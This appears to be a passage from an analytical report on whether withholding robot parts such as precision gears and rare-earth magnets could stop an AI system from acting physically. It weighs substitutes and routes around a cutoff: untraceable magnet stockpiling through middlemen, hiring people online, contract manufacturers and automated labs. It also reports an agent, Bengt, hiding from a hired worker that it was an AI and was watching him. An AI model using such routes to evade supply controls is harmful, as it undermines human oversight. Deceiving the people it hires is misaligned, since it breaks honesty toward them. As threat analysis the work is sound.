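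- *Global Harmonic Drive Precision Gear Reducers Market Research Report 2023* (2023) credits the three largest makers with 88% of revenue in 2022.

The 70% and 85% figures may well describe the same market, since the 70% covers more than one type of precision reducer and the 85% covers only strain-wave gears. Cheung testified that strain-wave gears and RV reducers each make up around 40% of the market for industrial-robot reducers. If Harmonic Drive makes 85% of strain-wave gears, it has 34% of the whole market. Nabtesco claims about 60% of reducers for medium-to-large robot joints, and if these are mostly RV reducers, it has another 24%. Together the two companies would then have 58% of the whole market, or 72.5% of strain-wave gears and RV reducers alone.

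The 85% figure is harder to reconcile with Chinese sales. Cheung also reports that Leaderdrive, the largest Chinese maker, had 15% of the world market in 2023, which would leave nothing for the smaller makers he lists. He puts Leaderdrive's share of the Chinese market at 26% that year and Harmonic Drive's at 38% in 2022. If Leaderdrive sold all its gears in China, the country would have bought about 58% of the world's supply. With 38% of the Chinese market, Harmonic Drive could then have had at most 64% of the world market, even if it made every gear sold outside China. That maximum would be higher if Leaderdrive exported some of its gears, and the two years don't match exactly, but Harmonic Drive's share of units sold is probably well below 85%.

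Part of the gap may come from the difference between units and revenue. If Leaderdrive's gears cost 40% less than everyone else's, 15% of units would bring in less than 10% of revenue.

For premise 3, the claim that a few suppliers can withhold the part, it matters more that a large second maker exists in another country. Japan regulates Harmonic Drive and China regulates Leaderdrive, so a joint refusal would probably need the two governments to cooperate. Harmonic Drive makes some of its gears in the United States and Germany, but nobody has published a verified breakdown of its output by site. Many more companies make planetary gearboxes, a more ordinary type, according to TrendForce's *Promising Future for Humanoid Robots Spurs Growth in Reducer Industry*.

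Current humanoid production does not seem to strain the supply of these gears. One Harmonic Drive plant in Japan expanded its capacity to 220,000 gears a month in 2022, or 2.6 million a year. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, uses 14. If the 38,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted in the first nine months of 2026 had each used 14, they would have needed about 530,000 gears, a fifth of the plant's yearly capacity. However, industrial arms use the same gears, and a tenfold rise in humanoid production would raise the humanoids' share of demand to about twice the plant's yearly capacity.

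### Magnets, from mine to motor

The magnets in robot motors contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals. The most important for magnets are neodymium and praseodymium, and manufacturers often add dysprosium and terbium to improve performance. After the ore is mined, a plant concentrates it and separates it into individual oxides, which is difficult because the elements are chemically similar. Other plants turn the oxides into metals and alloys, and a magnet factory presses and heats alloy powder into finished magnets.

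China's share rises along this chain. According to the International Energy Agency's analysis *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the sintered magnets, the main high-performance kind. Its share of magnet production was about 50% in 2005. A new mine in Australia or the United States therefore does little to reduce a motor maker's dependence on China if the ore still has to go there for separation.

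NDTV Profit, an Indian business news site, and McKinsey both put China's share of rare earth mining at 69%, compared with the IEA's 60%. NDTV Profit's figure covers the oxides of all rare earths, including abundant ones such as cerium that are little use in robot magnets, while the IEA counts only the four magnet elements. Estimates of China's share of finished magnets are close: 94% from the IEA, 92% from NDTV Profit and 90% of capacity from McKinsey, which gives Japan and the United States 3% each.

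China's share of refining has begun to fall, from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, after new projects opened in the United States and Malaysian output grew, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The agency projects a share of 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time.

Estimates of the magnet material in one humanoid range from about 1.3 to 4.5 kg. Part of the difference probably comes from which actuators analysts count. Optimus has 28 in its body and another 50 in its latest hands, so leaving out the hands lowers the total. Gearing also affects the amount, because a joint with a high gear ratio needs less torque from its motor, so the motor can be smaller and contain less magnet material.

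This range hardly affects estimates of current demand. Even at 4.5 kg each, 38,000 humanoids contain about 170 tonnes of magnets, less than 0.1% of the roughly 300,000 tonnes the world makes each year. But it makes a big difference to long-range forecasts. NDTV Profit reports a scenario from a newsletter, Cross Currents, in which humanoids use 500,000 tonnes a year by 2050. That would mean about 110 million new robots a year at 4.5 kg each, or 385 million at 1.3 kg.

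The magnets for 100 humanoids weigh between 130 and 450 kg and would fit on a pallet. Most of the world's supply comes from one country, but a single buyer could easily stockpile such a small quantity before supply is cut, and the magnets would be hard to trace if a middleman resold them.

### How long new capacity takes

McKinsey ranks parts by risk but does not say how many years a new factory takes. Leaderdrive, which already knew how to make strain-wave gears, took about two to three years to build a plant that can make 500,000 of them a year. It began work in 2018 and opened the plant in the last quarter of 2020, according to its profile on the Shanghai Stock Exchange website. A newcomer would also need to learn the process and persuade customers to test and approve its product.

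Assembling complete actuators can go faster. McKinsey describes an unnamed large car-parts and industrial supplier that went from having no humanoid business to being an important actuator supplier in under two years. Figure AI, a Californian humanoid maker that designs its own actuators, opened a factory in 2025 with capacity for 12,000 robots a year. It plans to reach 100,000 robots and 3 million actuators over four years, but this plan is weak evidence of what it will build.

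Magnet production probably takes longest to expand. The IEA says that few companies outside China make the processing machinery, and that buyers often wait several years for it. Even with their planned expansions, existing plants outside China would meet only about a quarter of the demand outside China for refined magnet metals in 2035, and well under a fifth of the demand for magnets. Projects that companies have announced but not yet built would narrow the gap but not close it.

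Roller screws and force sensors fall somewhere in between. McKinsey mentions long lead times for the screws and a shortage of calibration equipment for the sensors. For motors, drive electronics and batteries, most of the delay comes from adapting and certifying an existing product.

Many of these delays have an economic cause. Suppliers do not build dedicated production lines because humanoid makers order too little, and without those lines humanoids stay expensive. McKinsey thinks predictable orders over several years would help to break this cycle. A rich buyer could place such orders.

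### What China imports

Chinese robot makers also depend on foreign parts, despite China's large share of magnets and humanoids. A common claim is that China imports about 70% of its precision actuators and 90% of its ball screws, which use rolling steel balls to turn rotation into straight-line motion. The Body Problem credits these figures to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. They appear in *Made in China 2025*, by Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), a paper by the Commission's staff that the Commission does not necessarily endorse. The paper gives the 70% figure for "actuators", not "precision actuators", though it lists them among advanced components.

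The 90% appears to come from an even narrower claim in Cheung's testimony, which the staff paper cites among the sources for its import figures. Citing the Chinese brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan, Cheung testified that Japanese and European companies held 90% of China's market for planetary roller screws in 2022. Some of those screws may not have been imported, because foreign companies may have factories in China. Cheung later wrote that China imported four out of five of the planetary roller screws sold there in 2023. So there is evidence that China depended heavily on foreign suppliers for the most demanding screws three or four years ago, but little evidence about ordinary ball screws or about 2026.

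China relies much less on foreign suppliers for less advanced parts. Blaugher and colleagues report that Chinese companies supply only 30% of the country's robot components overall but 80% to 90% of mid-range ones. This reliance can also fall quickly. Link-touch, a Chinese company, reportedly had over 70% of the Chinese market for six-axis force sensors in humanoid robots in 2024, although Cheung's source for this is a post on Zhihu, a question-and-answer website.

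Factories in China produce over 80% of the RV reducers used there, according to the chief scientist of a Chinese reducer company, but the industry imports about 90% of its production equipment, mostly from Japan. Japan's Fanuc and Mitsubishi and Germany's Siemens together account for 69% of Chinese sales in the wider market for computer-controlled machine tools.

Japan and Germany in turn need Chinese magnets for their motors. Each side can hurt the other by refusing supply, so both have a reason to hesitate. This may not protect a small buyer such as the pump workshop, since neither side loses much by turning it away.

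### The price gap

Chinese parts are often much cheaper. Casado and Neuberger say that Leaderdrive's strain-wave gears perform comparably to those of Harmonic Drive and Sumitomo and cost 30% to 50% less. They wrote this for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as part of an argument for looser American regulation of robots. Cheung, however, testified that Chinese reducers still lag behind Japanese ones in precision and durability. If the gears wear out sooner, buyers save less than the difference in price.

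Cheung also reports that Kunwei, a Chinese company, makes force sensors for 30% less than equivalents from ATI, the American market leader. By one estimate, force sensors account for up to 15% of a humanoid's component costs, so the cheaper sensors would save at most 4.5% of the total. Similar savings on other parts add up. In 2025 Unitree was selling a humanoid for $5,900, less than a fifth of the low end of McKinsey's range for parts alone. However, a cheap humanoid is unlikely to match the strength or precision of an expensive one.

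These comparisons cover individual parts, and the price gap for a whole actuator depends on which parts are in it. If Leaderdrive turned a buyer away, the buyer would pay 1.4 to 2 times as much for a strain-wave gear from Harmonic Drive, if Harmonic Drive agreed to sell. The pumps would then cost somewhat more to make, but the workshop would not stop.

### Tesla's layers of suppliers

Tesla's Optimus, which NDTV Profit says entered production in August 2026, shows how these dependencies combine. Elon Musk told investors in late 2025 that the supply chain for humanoids was "non-existent" and that Tesla would have to make many parts itself. McKinsey says that Tesla designs its own motors and gearboxes. But it reportedly buys much of the hardware from Chinese companies, and The Body Problem and Cheung name several:

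- Sanhua reportedly supplies linear actuators. Chinese financial media reported an order worth $685 million, which Tesla has not confirmed.
- Tuopu reportedly supplies rotary joint modules.
- Leaderdrive and Shuanghuan reportedly supply reducers.
- Xinjian reportedly supplies planetary roller screws.

The best-documented evidence comes from Thailand, whose investment board approved plans in February 2026 by Sanhua, Tuopu, Xinjian and two other Chinese companies to build factories for Tesla's robot components. The approvals show that the companies plan to supply Tesla, but not how much Tesla will buy. American companies rarely disclose such details. The Body Problem examined the annual reports of six robotics and automation firms and found that all acknowledged relying on single suppliers, but none named the suppliers or the parts.

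Sanhua and Tuopu mainly assemble modules, and they still buy many precision components from Japan and Europe. An Optimus joint may therefore contain Chinese magnets and Japanese bearings, be assembled by a Chinese company and end up in an American factory.

A refusal to supply would have different effects at different layers. If China withheld licences for finished joints, Tesla would lose them as soon as its stocks ran out. Joints assembled in Thailand might escape that rule, but the magnets inside them would probably still have to be exported from China. If Japan stopped selling precision components to Chinese assemblers, Tesla would feel the effect later, once the assemblers had used up their stocks. A ban on selling machine tools would take the longest to have an effect, because the tools already in Chinese factories would keep cutting gears for years.

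Figure designs and assembles most of its robot itself, and Boston Dynamics relies on Hyundai Mobis. Both approaches reduce dependence on Chinese assemblers, but even a company that makes its own motors still needs a source of magnets.

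## Can machines do the work with cheaper or weaker parts?

A motor maker that cannot buy rare-earth magnets can switch to ferrite, a magnetic ceramic made mainly of iron oxide. Ferrite is cheap and contains no rare earths, and according to *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014), factories make more tonnes of it each year than of any other magnet. It is also much weaker, so a ferrite motor has to be larger to do the same work. Precision gears, force sensors and robot hands have cheaper substitutes too. Premise 4 depends on whether a robot with these substitutes works less well or does not work at all.

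### Replacing rare-earth magnets with ferrite

A standard formula links a motor's torque to the size of its rotor:

torque = 2 × shear stress × rotor volume

Shear stress is the sideways pull on each square metre of the rotor's surface, across the narrow air gap between rotor and coils. In *Draft*, a paper on a robot design tool, Nguyen, Coelho and Kim (2026) write the same relation as torque = 2πσr²ℓ, where σ is the shear stress, r the rotor's radius and ℓ its length.

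A motor's shear stress, the sideways magnetic pull on each unit of rotor surface, increases with the current in the coils and the magnetic flux from the magnets. If the current and layout stay the same, it is roughly proportional to the magnets' remanence, the flux density a magnet keeps by itself. Remanence is about 1.3 tesla for a neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnet and 0.4 tesla for ferrite. Replacing NdFeB with ferrite therefore divides the shear stress by about 3.25, so the rotor needs about 3.25 times the volume to produce the same torque.

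The elbow motor in the pump workshop produces 0.5 N·m. The thesis *High performance and low cost permanent magnet devices* reports a shear stress of just over 20,000 newtons per square metre for a motor with natural air cooling. At 20,000, the elbow motor's rotor needs a volume of 0.5 ÷ (2 × 20,000) cubic metres, or 12.5 cubic centimetres. With ferrite magnets, the shear stress falls to about 6,200 and the volume rises to about 40 cubic centimetres. A rotor 3 cm across would then have to be 5.7 cm long instead of 1.8 cm.

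Drives & Controls' *Rare-earth-free reluctance motors for EVs could be world's first* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb, a motor three times the size. But engineers can reduce the extra size by redesigning the rotor. In a spoke rotor, the magnets sit around the shaft like the spokes of a wheel, and the iron between each pair gathers their flux into one narrow pole. *Electromagnetic Analysis of Ferrite Spoke-Type PMSM for Light-Duty EVs* (Ghalavand, Ilamparithi and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a motor. Danyang Cui built one for her doctoral thesis, defended at Uppsala University in November 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Svensk innovation*. The Japanese car-parts maker Astemo instead shapes the rotor's iron so that the coils pull on it directly, and adds ferrite magnets to strengthen the pull, according to its *Driving a sustainable future with rare-earth-free motors*.

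| Ferrite motor | Compared with a neodymium motor | Other drawbacks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astemo | About 30% larger and heavier | Coils need oil cooling | Company's own figures; on sale around 2030 |
| Cui | Active part 61% longer, motor 34% heavier | Needs 360 volts instead of 260; can lose torque permanently in severe cold | Tested prototype, but the neodymium motor is a computer model |
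| Ghalavand and colleagues | Same outer size, 11% more torque | Torque varies by about 6% to 7% as the motor turns, against under 0.15% | Simulation |

The weaker magnets probably produced more torque in the last result because all the simulated motors share the same coils and outer dimensions, which the engineers chose after working out how much space a ferrite motor needs. A neodymium motor designed from scratch could have been smaller. The layout also matters a great deal. A ferrite version with ten magnetic poles instead of 20 produced only 31.3 N·m, compared with 44.5 N·m for the neodymium motor.

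Cui's figures are a better guide to the penalty. But her motor uses about 5% less electricity per kilometre than the modelled neodymium motor, even after allowing for the heavier car. She had no industrial partner, and Elektroniktidningen's *Elbilsmotorn klarar sig utan sällsynta jordartsmetaller* notes that the design still needs tests of reliability and working life. Valente, Ullah and Shahaj also went beyond simulation, describing tests of an 80-kilowatt ferrite motor for vehicles.

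These motors are all vehicle-sized. A robot's elbow has less room for features such as oil-cooled coils, so its penalty may be larger than 30% or so. It should still be well below the factor of 3.25, which assumes no redesign.

### Where the extra weight matters

An arm bolted to a bench can tolerate heavier motors, especially near its base. It could also keep a small rotor and use a higher gear ratio. With ferrite magnets and no redesign, the elbow motor would produce about 0.15 N·m. A ratio of 325 instead of 100 would restore the elbow's full 37.5 N·m, if the gears were equally efficient, but the elbow would turn at 9 revolutions a minute instead of 30. Bending it by 30 degrees would take about half a second instead of a sixth of a second, so the workshop would make pumps a little more slowly.

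A walking robot has a harder time because its legs carry all its other motors. Nguyen and colleagues find that actuators make up a median of 54% of a humanoid's mass and 45% of a four-legged robot's. Power Systems Design reports a similar estimate of 56% for humanoids from the research firm IDTechEx.

Suppose ferrite makes every actuator in a 60 kg humanoid 34% heavier, as in Cui's car motor. The actuators weighed 32 kg before, so the robot gains 11 kg. Its joints must now move 71 kg, which takes more torque and therefore even heavier actuators. Nguyen and colleagues find that an actuator's mass rises with its torque to the power of 0.67. If the torque a robot needs is proportional to its weight, the robot's weight levels off at about 80 kg, a third more than the original. This rough estimate overstates the increase by assuming that gearboxes and housings grow as much as motors do, but understates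 it by leaving the frame and battery unchanged.

Higher gearing helps less in a leg than in an arm. Gears multiply a rotor's inertia, its resistance to sudden changes of speed, by the square of the gear ratio. Raising the ratio from 100 to 325 therefore makes the joint resist a sudden knock about ten times as strongly, and the gears and frame have to withstand the shock. This hardly matters for an arm that places parts gently, but a running quadruped's feet hit the ground with a force of up to three times its body weight, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026).

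A walking robot can use weaker motors if it is smaller. In simulations from *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (2026), the torque needed for walking rises with roughly the third or fourth power of leg length, depending on how the robot's mass grows with its size. Halving leg length would cut the required torque to between an eighth and a sixteenth. A robot that small could still inspect a factory, but it couldn't lift much.

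### Motors without permanent magnets

Some motors need no permanent magnets. BMW already sells electric cars with motors whose rotors contain coils instead, which become magnets when current flows through them. Jacobs writes in *BMW, GM, and startups are rethinking EV motors to reduce rare-earth dependence* that these motors used to be heavier, bulkier and often less efficient, but that BMW's engineers say they have fixed many of these drawbacks.

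More ambitious claims have less evidence. The British company Advanced Electric Machines says its magnet-free truck motor will deliver 5,000 N·m and weigh about 200 kg. That is about 25 N·m per kilogram, the same as the geared elbow joint in the earlier example, but without a gearbox. However, the motor exists only as a digital model, and Fakti.bg's *A 952-hp electric motor without rare-earth materials* reports that the first prototypes are due in the third quarter of 2027.

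New magnet materials are another possibility. Niron Magnetics (2026), an American company, makes iron nitride magnets without rare earths. In January it announced motor prototypes for robots and vehicles with the motor company Bimotal, but it published no torque measurements. The 2014 roadmap called magnets based on iron and nitrogen questionable because the compounds are not fully stable and hold their direction of magnetisation only weakly. Niron may have solved these problems, but a press release is not enough to show it. Alnico, an older alloy of aluminium, nickel and cobalt, is stronger than ferrite but weaker than rare-earth magnets, and Power Progress' *Rare earth magnet alternatives for electric motors* (2026) notes that cobalt has supply problems too.

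Humanoid makers do not seem to be preparing to switch away from NdFeB magnets. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, a newsletter's analysis of about 530,000 patents, reports that every major humanoid uses these magnets and that none of the makers has filed a patent on alternatives for its actuators. It counts roughly 2,500 patents on reluctance motors, which can work without magnets. Appliance makers such as Gree and LG lead in one of the main types, which they developed for air-conditioner compressors. The analysis relies on a commercial database and could miss patents that a company such as Tesla files under cars. If it is right, the technology exists, but someone would still have to adapt it to robot joints. This could take years, which matters because premise 4 depends on a deadline.

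### Replacing precision gears

Many legged robots already do without strain-wave gears. They use a quasi-direct drive, a large, flat motor with a low gear ratio, typically between 6 and 10. Frey and colleagues explain that older electric motors produced too little torque, so they needed high gearing, which made the joints stiff and easy to damage. Custom motors with a wide rotor and a short body solved this, and Unitree uses the approach in both its quadrupeds and its humanoids.

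With a gear ratio of 9 instead of 100, the motor has to produce about 11 times the torque, so it has to be much larger, but the gearbox can be smaller. In Nguyen and colleagues' survey of 114 actuators, these two effects roughly cancel out, so the gear ratio has very little influence on weight for a given output torque. It affects volume more. The survey's formula implies that an actuator with a ratio of 9 is about 50% bulkier than one with a ratio of 100, though the formula is typically off by about 30% for any one product. The survey compares actuators by their peak torque, which a motor may sustain only briefly. A low-geared arm that holds a heavy load needs a large current continuously, which heats the motor.

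Quasi-direct drives can also replace force sensors, which McKinsey rated as high-risk parts. Joint torque in these drives is nearly proportional to motor current, so the electronics can estimate the torque from the current. This works poorly with high gearing, because friction and inertia mask the effect of small outside forces on the motor, as *Alternative Metrics to Select Motors for Quasi-Direct Drive Actuators* (2022) explains.

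Torque-controlled drives can be inexpensive. *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) describes a quadruped with eight powered joints that uses hobby motors, 9:1 gearing and no separate joint force sensors. Its materials cost about €4,000. Its main drawback is uneven torque at very low speeds. The robot in *The Penn Jerboa* (2015) has no gearboxes, but its legs are only about 10 cm long.

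Replacing strain-wave gears with stronger motors increases the need for rare-earth magnets. *Quasi-Direct Drive Actuation for a Lightweight Hip Exoskeleton* (2020) describes a motor with rare-earth (NdFeB) magnets that produces 8 N·m per kilogram, compared with 0.7 for a commercial motor. The motor's layout accounts for some of this difference, but switching to ferrite magnets would still reduce its torque by about two-thirds. A robot maker without strain-wave gears can use stronger motors, and one without rare-earth magnets can use more gearing, but one without either has to combine ferrite motors with additional conventional gears. The resulting joint is likely to be slow and bulky, which may be good enough for a bench arm but not for a running robot.

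Ordinary planetary gears are the easiest replacement to buy. Nguyen and colleagues' survey includes 33 actuators with built-in planetary gears, at ratios from 7 to 64. Another option is a cycloidal gear, in which an off-centre disc rolls around inside a ring of pins and turns slowly as it does so. The RV reducers in large industrial arms already contain a cycloidal stage. *Humanoid Robots in 2026* counts seven patents on cycloidal gears from Figure AI, as many as from the German bearing maker Schaeffler. These patents suggest that Figure wants an alternative to strain-wave gears, but they do not show how the two types compare in weight, looseness or working life.

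### Hydraulics and wheels

Hydraulic robots move their joints with pressurised fluid, so the joints need no electric motors or precision gearboxes. Boston Dynamics built its BigDog quadruped and early Atlas humanoids this way, and they could walk and recover their balance on rough ground. Frey and colleagues say that hydraulics provide more power for their weight than electric motors, but that interest has faded because hydraulic systems are complex, inefficient, noisy, prone to leaks, and expensive to build and maintain. These drawbacks are good reasons to choose electric motors when a company can buy them, but they would matter less to a buyer who cannot. That buyer would still need pumps and fast, accurate valves, which have their own suppliers.

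Wheels avoid most of the problem. A wheeled robot needs far fewer motors than a humanoid and doesn't have to balance on one foot. Legs let a robot climb stairs and step over obstacles, so how much a robot loses by using wheels depends on the building, and it may lose nothing in a workshop with a flat floor.

### Can better control make up for worse hardware?

Control software can correct some hardware faults. Uneven torque from a motor usually follows the same pattern with every turn, so a controller can learn the pattern and adjust the current to cancel much of it. Backlash, the looseness between gear teeth, is harder to correct. One degree of backlash in the elbow lets the end of a half-metre forearm move by almost 9 mm, too much for starting a screw. A camera near the gripper can measure this error, and the controller can move the arm towards each hole from the same side to keep the gear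 teeth pressed together. But software cannot get more torque out of a motor than its magnets and coils can produce, or react to a force that no sensor detects.

The best evidence that software can tolerate variable hardware comes from walking. Developers train a controller in simulation while randomly changing the robot's properties, so that it learns to walk despite the differences. Frey and colleagues say that this makes controllers resilient but sacrifices some performance, because the controller learns an average solution that isn't ideal for any particular robot. Newer controllers lose less performance by estimating the robot's properties as it moves and adapting to them. However, walking requires less precision than a task like inserting a screw, because a robot can usually put its foot down a centimetre to one side without harm.

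The evidence is much thinner for precise work. Bethel and colleagues point out a research gap on degraded sensors, loose gears and uneven torque, although researchers could measure the effects of all three on existing robots. A simple test would be to loosen an arm's gears in small steps and count how often it can still start a screw. If an arm worked well with cheaper gears than its maker specifies, more factories could supply the gears. Bethel and colleagues also call for automated ways to relearn how a robot behaves after someone replaces a component, and to transfer trained control software to the changed robot. Both would shorten the time needed to switch to a substitute.

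### What crude hands can do

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance, helps show whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a remote operator can make a robot fold a shirt, its arms and grippers are good enough to fold that shirt. A failure is much weaker evidence that they are inadequate, because the operator may be struggling with delayed video or a poor sense of depth.

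In a test for *The Wall Street Journal*, an operator with a virtual-reality headset used NEO, a $20,000 humanoid made by 1X, to load a dishwasher, get a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. The robot was slow and clumsy. Researchers have also recorded people remotely controlling robots through large numbers of tasks to train AI models, often with grippers much simpler than a human hand. Most of the recordings show light household and tabletop work, and few involve tools or large forces. The recordings are therefore good evidence that simple grippers can handle pump parts, but not that such grippers can free a rusted bolt.

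Robots can also do some of this work without an operator. In 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist formerly at Google's Everyday Robots, set manipulation challenges that he thought robots could not yet do. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence showed its robots doing most of them with simple grippers and ordinary cameras. Holson then set harder challenges, which robots have yet to complete.

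A successful demonstration does not show how often a robot fails, which matters a lot in work with many steps. If a pump takes 20 steps and the arm gets each one right 95% of the time, only about 36% of pumps will be finished without a mistake. If the arm notices each mistake and can retry that step once, about 95% of pumps will be finished correctly, assuming that a failed attempt does no damage and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Better software could therefore greatly improve the output of the same crude hardware, if it can detect mistakes.

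Roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's humanoids will learn human dexterity, which he argues depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and current methods of training robots make no real attempt to reproduce them. He also says no robot hand has yet shown much dexterity across a wide range of tasks.

The main reply is that people can do a great deal with very little touch. A split-hook prosthesis has two rigid fingers, which the wearer opens by moving a shoulder to pull a cable. People farm, weld and work on building sites with these hooks. People whose fingertips have been numbed by researchers are clumsy at quick movements and grip harder than they need to, but they can still pick up a full glass without spilling it.

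These cases show that many useful tasks don't require sensitive fingertips, but not that a robot can manage without any sense of force. A hook user can feel the pull of the cable, and a person with numb fingertips still has feeling in the muscles and joints of the arm. A robot can get some sense of force from the current in its motors, but probably a much coarser one. The comparison also assumes that an AI system could control a crude hand as skilfully as a person does. Robots don't need to match human hands to assemble a pump, though Brooks may well be right that they won't match them soon.

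His objection is strongest for work that a camera can't see, such as fastening a connector behind a panel, and for work with floppy materials such as cables. People still do most wiring harness assembly. In a factory, engineers can avoid some of these tasks by changing the product or adding a specialised machine. An automatic screwdriver can detect a crossed thread from the way the torque rises, and a robot can apply a bead of sealant to the pump instead of fitting a rubber gasket. Avoiding such tasks is much harder with equipment that is already installed, so a crude robot is likely to be better at making new pumps than at repairing old ones.

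## Can an AI system act physically without robots of its own?

An AI system that cannot buy robot parts may still get its pumps assembled by hiring people, ordering from a factory, using an automated laboratory or controlling machines that somebody already owns. Premise 1 is that physical action needs machines or people, so refusing to sell it robot joints stops the system only if all these options fail too.

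In a safety test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, an errands website, to solve an online puzzle, though testers had to operate the website for it. Companies have since given far more freedom to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a bank card.

### Running a shop through employees

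Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, opened a shop in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. The lab signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time employees. Luna also set the prices, opening hours and decor, according to blooloop, a news site about visitor attractions.

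The founders told Good Morning America that they only observed the hiring. Andon Labs did help Luna with harder tasks such as permits, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, and the lab is the workers' legal employer. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab's staff, who can step in through the messaging service Slack.

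Luna was a poor manager. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and extra training for months but took no further action. The lab had to remind Luna of its own rules (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July, when Luna was running on another model, Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

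The shop makes sales but no profit. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. The loss is about equal to five months' rent at $7,500 a month. The AI system, Luna, still acted in the physical world, though inefficiently, by hiring people who unpacked the goods and served customers.

### Hiring strangers for single errands

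Another agent from Andon Labs, Bengt, did something closer to pump assembly. According to *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Bengt found a gig worker online to put together a gym, phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through a camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. Bengt did not tell the man that it was an AI or that it was watching him. He had already guessed that it was an AI because it "sounded like a bot" on the phone, and he had no complaints. The job did not require a robot, though this is a single success reported by the company that built the agent.

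RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, is meant to make such hiring routine. AI agents can search it for people by skill, place and price, and post tasks for them. Typical errands include collecting parcels, taking photographs and attending meetings, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people have signed up, by the platform's own count.

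There seems to be much less work than these numbers suggest. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed 303 listings that were public on 20 February. The listings had places for 12,049 workers, at a median of $25 each, while the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, or about 45 for every place. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no places filled. According to Futurism, a *Wired* writer who offered his services at $20 an hour received no messages on his first afternoon and cut his rate to $5.

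It is also unclear how many of the employers are AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the listings, about a third, came through software connections instead of the ordinary website. A person may have been behind some of these, and a program can also use the website. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 tasks from a snapshot taken on 31 May. Almost all were on RentAHuman, and two rival sites were almost empty. Nearly half of the tasks (48.5%) required physical action, but only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks.

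There were therefore plenty of willing workers but little serious demand from AI agents. However, both studies were based on advertisements, so they can't show how often an agent succeeds when it seriously tries to get an errand done.

### Ordering from suppliers and factories

An AI system could also order finished pumps instead of assembling them. A contract manufacturer, a factory that makes goods to other companies' designs, already has machines and staff, so the AI system would need no robot joints.

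Andon Labs' agents have shown that AI systems can buy ordinary goods, though not always the right ones. At a café the lab started in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode, according to the lab's account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

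These mistakes did little harm because people in the room noticed them. An order for custom parts carries more risk. If a drawing gives the wrong diameter for a pump shaft, a factory may make a thousand shafts of that diameter. A careful manufacturer would check the drawing and send a sample first, but the AI system would then need someone to measure the sample. Retail purchases are therefore only modest evidence that an agent could get a new product manufactured by itself. Ordering an existing pump from a catalogue is much easier than having a new one made.

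### A laboratory under GPT-5's direction

Automated laboratories need fewer people for each experiment. OpenAI connected GPT-5, one of its language models, to a laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots carry out experiments that customers specify in software. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with four steps:

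1. GPT-5 designed a plate of 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.
2. Software checked that the design was complete and that the laboratory's machines could carry it out.
3. Robotic arms moved the plate between instruments, which dispensed the liquids, kept them at the right temperature and measured how much protein they made.
4. GPT-5 received the results, interpreted them and designed new mixtures.

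After six rounds in six months, the best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the lowest published cost of $698. The paper reports 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580. The paper's figure is probably right, since its counts for the six rounds add up to 480.

Although the system was described as autonomous, people prepared the chemicals and loaded them into the machines. In the first round, results from some copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, so the researchers changed several of the solutions to help the machines dispense them accurately. Typical variation then fell to 17%. The researchers also bought chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested, but most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale. A shortage of inputs therefore limited GPT-5 even though it had robots to use.

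It is hard to tell how much of the saving was GPT-5's own work. After the third round, the researchers switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the cell contents. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper reporting the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The $422 figure also comes from small tubes, which people filled by hand in the one round where the GPT-5 paper describes them.

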